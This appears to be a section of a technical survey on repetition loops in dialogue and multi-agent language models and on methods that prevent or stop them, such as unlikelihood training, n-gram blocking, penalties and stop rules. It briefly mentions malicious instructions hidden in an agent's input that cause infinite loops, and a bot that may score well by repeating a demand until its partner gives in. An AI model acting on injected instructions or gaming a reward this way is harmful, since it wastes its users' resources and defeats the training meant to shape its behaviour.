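Recent self-play systems use more varied methods. Kuba and colleagues combined a KL penalty with ratings from a frozen copy of the model, while Vaduguru and colleagues relied on a fixed listener. Liao and colleagues' method resembles the imitation step of seeded iterated learning, except that their model copied only successful games, while students in seeded iterated learning copy their teacher's messages whether or not those messages succeed.

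## Preventing and stopping loops

A loop can consist of good English, so training that keeps a model close to human usage may not prevent it. Developers can address repetition when they train the model, when a program chooses the next message, or while the conversation is running.

### Training against repetition

Imitation training raises the probability of the words people wrote, but the model never sees its own repetitions, so nothing directly makes them less likely. Unlikelihood training adds a loss that does. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to chatbots. The model writes a reply, and a program marks each word that belongs to a word sequence already used, either in the conversation so far or earlier in the same reply. Training then minimises

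imitation loss + α × Σ −ln(1 − p(w)),

where the sum runs over the marked words, p(w) is the probability that the model gave to word w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A marked word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The loss therefore pushes hardest against near-certain repeats, which are the ones that keep a loop going.

The researchers tested this on casual chats between people with assigned personas. The share of the model's word sequences that already appeared in the context fell by 69%, from 11.3% to 3.5%, and repeats within a reply fell by 89%. Perplexity barely changed. In a separate test on long answers to questions, perplexity rose only when α was very high.

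Suppressing one kind of repetition can increase another. In conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalizing only word sequences repeated from the context cut their rate from 44% to 23%, but repetition within a reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. People also repeated word sequences from the context in these conversations, at a rate of 16%, so the ideal rate was not zero.

In these tests, the model wrote a single reply to a human-written conversation. The results show that the model copied less, but not that two instances of it could talk for 50 turns without looping.

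Reinforcement learning can discourage repetition too. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for simulated social situations and multiplied the reward for each message by one minus its word-pair overlap with the speaker's previous message. A message that would earn 0.8 gets 0.4 if the overlap is 0.5, and an exact copy gets nothing, even if repeating the message was the right choice. Without this factor, the model achieved its goals almost as well (7.59 instead of 7.63 out of 10), but a broader score that also covers relationships and believability fell from 3.69 to 3.53.

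Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, rewarded differences in meaning instead of wording. Three copies of a small Qwen model talked for 200 rounds without a set topic. At each step the model wrote six candidate messages, and training favoured those least similar to the last two rounds and to the start of the conversation. The conversations quickly moved away from their starting point but then showed no clear sign of exploring further. The copies ended up repeating a small set of often nonsensical words, which differed from run to run. The KL penalty used in training did not prevent this.

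### Changing how the program chooses words

Other controls leave the weights alone and change the choice of words. See and colleagues adjusted the score of every possible next word:

adjusted score = ln p(word) + weight × repeat.

Here "repeat" is 1 if the word would complete a word pair that the bot has already used, and 0 otherwise. A weight of −2 multiplies the word's probability by about 0.14 before the program rescales all the probabilities. A weight of minus infinity rules the word out, which is called n-gram blocking.

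Controlling repetition in this way improved every aspect of conversation that the crowd workers rated. The researchers had also tried to teach the model to control its own repetition, but human conversations contained too few examples of repetition for it to learn from.

One bot asked too few questions because it was penalized for reusing word pairs from earlier messages, such as "do you". The researchers fixed this by using that penalty only to rank the candidate messages after the bot had written them. The share of messages with a question rose from about 80% to 99.5%, and repetition across messages increased slightly.

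Another common method, the repetition penalty, divides the raw scores of words that have already appeared by a number such as 1.2. Suppose the only options are "hat", with a score of 4, and "ball", with a score of 3. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If only "hat" has already appeared, dividing its score by 1.2 lowers its probability to 58%.

In *Taming Repetition in Dialogue Generation*, Xi, Pu and Mao (2022) explain that when such penalties are too strong, a bot asked for a hot dog may avoid the word "hot" and reply "There is no cold dog left". Penalties also made dull replies such as "I don't know" more likely. The researchers measured these effects in a Chinese chatbot, using the kind of penalties that See and colleagues subtracted from each word's score.

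| Replies | Words shared with the message they answer | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.74 | 0.61 |
| No penalty | 3.51 | 0.41 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Penalty of 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without a penalty, the bot copied twice as many words as people did. A penalty of 0.5 brought copying close to the human level, but replies to different messages became more alike. Controlling repetition within a conversation can therefore reduce variety across conversations.

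Xi and colleagues then trained two small classifiers to predict, word by word, whether repetition was appropriate, one for repeats of the partner's words and one for repeats within the reply. The program blocked repeats only when the classifiers predicted they were inappropriate. On a four-point scale, judges gave the bot's use of repetition 1.81 without any control, 2.20 and 2.38 with two fixed penalties, and 2.61 with the classifiers. Human replies scored 3.58. The test used 100 single replies, so it can't show how the method affects long conversations.

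### Removing whole messages

A program can also let the model write complete messages and then discard the repetitive ones. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues did this in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) with Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Meena wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the program sent the most probable one.

When people chatted with the basic version of Meena, about a third of the conversations repeated earlier turns toward the end. In one, Meena kept returning to the line "I'd love to go to Japan too," even after the person accused it of lying.

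The researchers added a rule to Meena that removed a candidate reply if it shared a long common subsequence with an earlier turn. This seemed to eliminate most of the repetition. Meena's quality score rose from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for people. The score is the average of two percentages, the share of replies that made sense and the share that were specific to the conversation. The final version also had a filter for sensitive or toxic replies, so the rule may not account for the whole gain.

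Because the rule acts on finished messages, it doesn't force the model to change direction in the middle of a sentence. But it works only if at least one candidate is different. If all 20 candidates repeat the same line, the program must either send one of them or generate more.

### When a negotiator should repeat itself

Blocking can do more damage in a negotiation, where the right reply is sometimes to repeat the previous offer. Suppose two bots are dividing a hat, two books and a ball. For the first bot, the hat is worth 8 points, each book 1 and the ball nothing. It offers, "I take the hat and you take the books and ball." Its partner asks which item it wants, and the bot begins to answer "I want the".

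The natural next word is "hat", but the bot has already used the pair "the hat". It has also used "the books", but not "the ball". Suppose these three words are the only options:

| Next word | No control | Weight of −2 on repeated pairs | Repeated pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 90% | 68% | 0% |
| Books | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Ball | 5% | 28% | 100% |

With the block, the bot asks for the one object that is worth nothing to it. Its partner may well agree, and the bot loses 8 points. The message is fluent and would score better on a measure of repeated word pairs. The bot could have written "I want that hat" without breaking the rule, but it has already written "the" by the time it reaches the blocked word.

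A softer penalty reduces the harm but still raises the chance of this mistake from 5% to 28%. Developers could exempt the names of objects and numbers, or use the penalty only to rank finished messages. They could also require a second check before intervening. *CANDID* (2026) describes such a check for agents that operate a computer. A rule first flags suspicious repetition, such as several clicks near the same point on the screen. The model then judges separately whether the next action would continue a loop without progress. The model isn't given the rule's evidence, because that evidence might bias its answer.

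In the negotiation, the equivalent check would test whether the partner's last message gave the bot a reason to repeat itself. A request for clarification would be a reason, and a counter-offer that the bot is going to refuse might be one too.

### From repeated words to repeated meanings

Blocking can also replace a verbatim loop with a paraphrased one. Suppose two copies keep saying goodbye, and the model chooses between "See you later" (60%), "Take care" (20%), "Bye for now" (15%) and a new topic (5%). If the program blocks "See you later", "Take care" rises to 50%, "Bye for now" to 37.5% and a new topic to 12.5%. If it then blocks "Take care", "Bye for now" rises to 75% and a new topic to 25%, so the most likely message is still a farewell.

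Some systems use this effect deliberately. *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) trained a chatbot through conversations with a simulated user and blocked some words so that it would produce paraphrases. This made its candidate replies more varied, but the same technique could lead a bot stuck on one idea to keep rephrasing it.

Kong and colleagues found a similar mismatch between words and meaning in 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, each among three copies of the same recent model. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it began, with an average embedding distance of only 0.19 between the first ten rounds and the last 500. In a separate comparison on six Reddit questions, with equal amounts of text, human discussions moved further from their starting point than conversations among models (0.51 against 0.37). Differences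 in the number of participants explained little of the gap.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the text became partly incoherent. The researchers also told models to treat the earlier conversation as a blacklist and choose a new direction that differed in at least three ways, such as topic, setting and format. In another test, they removed near-duplicates from the memories that a model could read. Neither change produced a statistically significant increase in the range of meanings.

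These results are weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of experiments. Most conditions had three conversations per model, so the study could have missed modest benefits. The main measure also compares each stretch of a conversation with the beginning, so it can miss progress in a conversation that stays on one subject, as a negotiation should.

### Stop rules and ways to leave

The simplest way to deal with a loop is to end the conversation. Khandelwal's program did so under any of three conditions:

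- The chatbot gave a dull reply, which the program recognised from a list of nine phrases.
- Two consecutive utterances matched by more than 80%.
- The conversation reached the maximum of 20 turns.

The program applied these rules only after a conversation had reached the average length in the human data. This protects early greetings and confirmations, but it also lets an early loop continue until then. After that point, if a negotiator confirms a deal by repeating its partner's offer, the overlap rule may stop the game before either player has entered the deal. The rule can also miss a paraphrased loop, which may then continue to the turn limit.

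The overlap rule was especially useful in this system because part of the training objective favoured similarity. One of the objective's three quality measures favoured messages that were closer in meaning to the chatbot's previous message than a random sentence would be, and an exact copy is as close as possible. The information-flow reward for the 2016 subtitle bots instead penalised similarity.

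Besides setting a stop rule, developers can let the speakers end a conversation themselves. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an agent that answers a simulated user's requests can call a "finish" tool when it has an answer, or send a message if it needs more information. If its search for an answer reaches 15 messages, it has to write a final reply. Letting speakers end a conversation can change its content as well as its length. When Anthropic gave copies of Claude Opus 4 this option, the copies usually left before the spiritual language and silence began.

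A separate model can also decide when to end the conversation. In *SPASM* (2026), this model reads the last few messages and ends the conversation only if the user has clearly finished, asks no question and raises no new problem. This rule would stop an exchange of farewells, but not a loop in which two copies of a model end every compliment with "What do you think?" Such questions may be common in long conversations, since Kong and colleagues found that all four model families they analysed became more questioning over time.

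A fixed limit is still necessary in case these judgments fail. If the program enforces the limit, it works even when the agent ignores its instructions. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 software projects that use language-model agents and confirmed 68 infinite-loop failures in 47 of them. In one failure, a program kept asking a model for a plan until it received one it could read, with no limit on the number of attempts. Attackers can also cause loops. *Agents of Chaos* cites research in which malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input caused infinite loops more than 80% of the time.

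### New information and different partners

Ending a conversation is wasteful if the speakers could still make progress. A person or program could instead give them something new, such as a search result, a deadline or a question. Maiti and colleagues suggested outside intervention as a next step after their base models fell into loops, but did not test it.

Kong and colleagues came closer to a test by briefly disturbing conversations with random material every 30 rounds. The disturbances had no lasting effect on the range of meanings. But a new offer or an unexpected fact might give the speakers a reason to change course, which random material does not. The researchers call for studies of human input and outside data.

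They also replaced three copies of one model with a group of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, but this didn't reliably help either. A human partner doesn't always break a loop. In the conversation about Japan, the person asked about Paris, said Meena was making them sad, and complained it was blocking them out, but Meena soon went back to Japan each time. The live partner in the speech experiments by Kim and colleagues, which had instructions to react to repetition, may have been more successful.

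Loops are probably easier to stop early. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studied reasoning models that repeated themselves while working on a problem, and found that interrupting a loop at its onset was significantly more effective than interrupting it once established. The models were not in dialogue, but the result fits the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

### Why the loop can return

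None of these interventions changes the model's weights, so the same opening can lead to the same loop in the next conversation. If the program interrupts a loop but keeps the transcript, the repeated sentences remain in the model's input and still make the model more likely to repeat them.

Deleting text from the transcript can create a different problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small agents that sometimes repeated a tool call that had just failed. Of the setups compared, removing the failed call from the transcript gave the worst results, presumably because the agent could no longer tell what it had already tried. Similarly, a negotiator that loses all record of a rejected offer may make it again.

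In the same study, reducing an agent's repetition did not help it complete more tasks. Banning exact repeats cut them from 31% to 8%, and the share of runs with loops fell from 29% to 12%. But in 18% of its actions, the agent wrote ordinary prose where it should have called a tool, which a ban on repetition could not fix. Adding an instruction raised the success rate by 17 percentage points but left repetition about the same.

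Sometimes the situation itself causes the loop. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes negotiations in which the other side demands something an agent is not allowed to do, such as signing a confidentiality agreement. The agent politely declines, the other side asks again, and the negotiation makes no progress. The agent is right to repeat its refusal, and rewording it would not help. One side has to change its terms, or the negotiation has to end.

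### Keeping loops out of the training data

If developers train a model on its own conversations, it can learn to repeat any loops they fail to remove. Their filter has to check how a conversation reached its result as well as whether it succeeded, because a bot that repeats a demand until its partner gives in may earn a high score.

Khandelwal's system scored every simulated message on its relevance, its coherence and its connection to the chatbot's previous message. Messages that scored at least 0.8 on all three went into the best group, those between 0.6 and 0.8 into the second, and the others into the lowest. Training then raised the estimated reward for messages in the top two groups and lowered it for the rest. It therefore used bad messages as examples of what to avoid, whereas a simple filter would have discarded them. But a fluent repetition could still score well, so this method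 needs a separate check for loops.

Clean training data doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid repetition. Meena's developers removed messages that appeared more than 100 times and replies that overlapped heavily with the message they answered before training the model. The basic version still often repeated itself.
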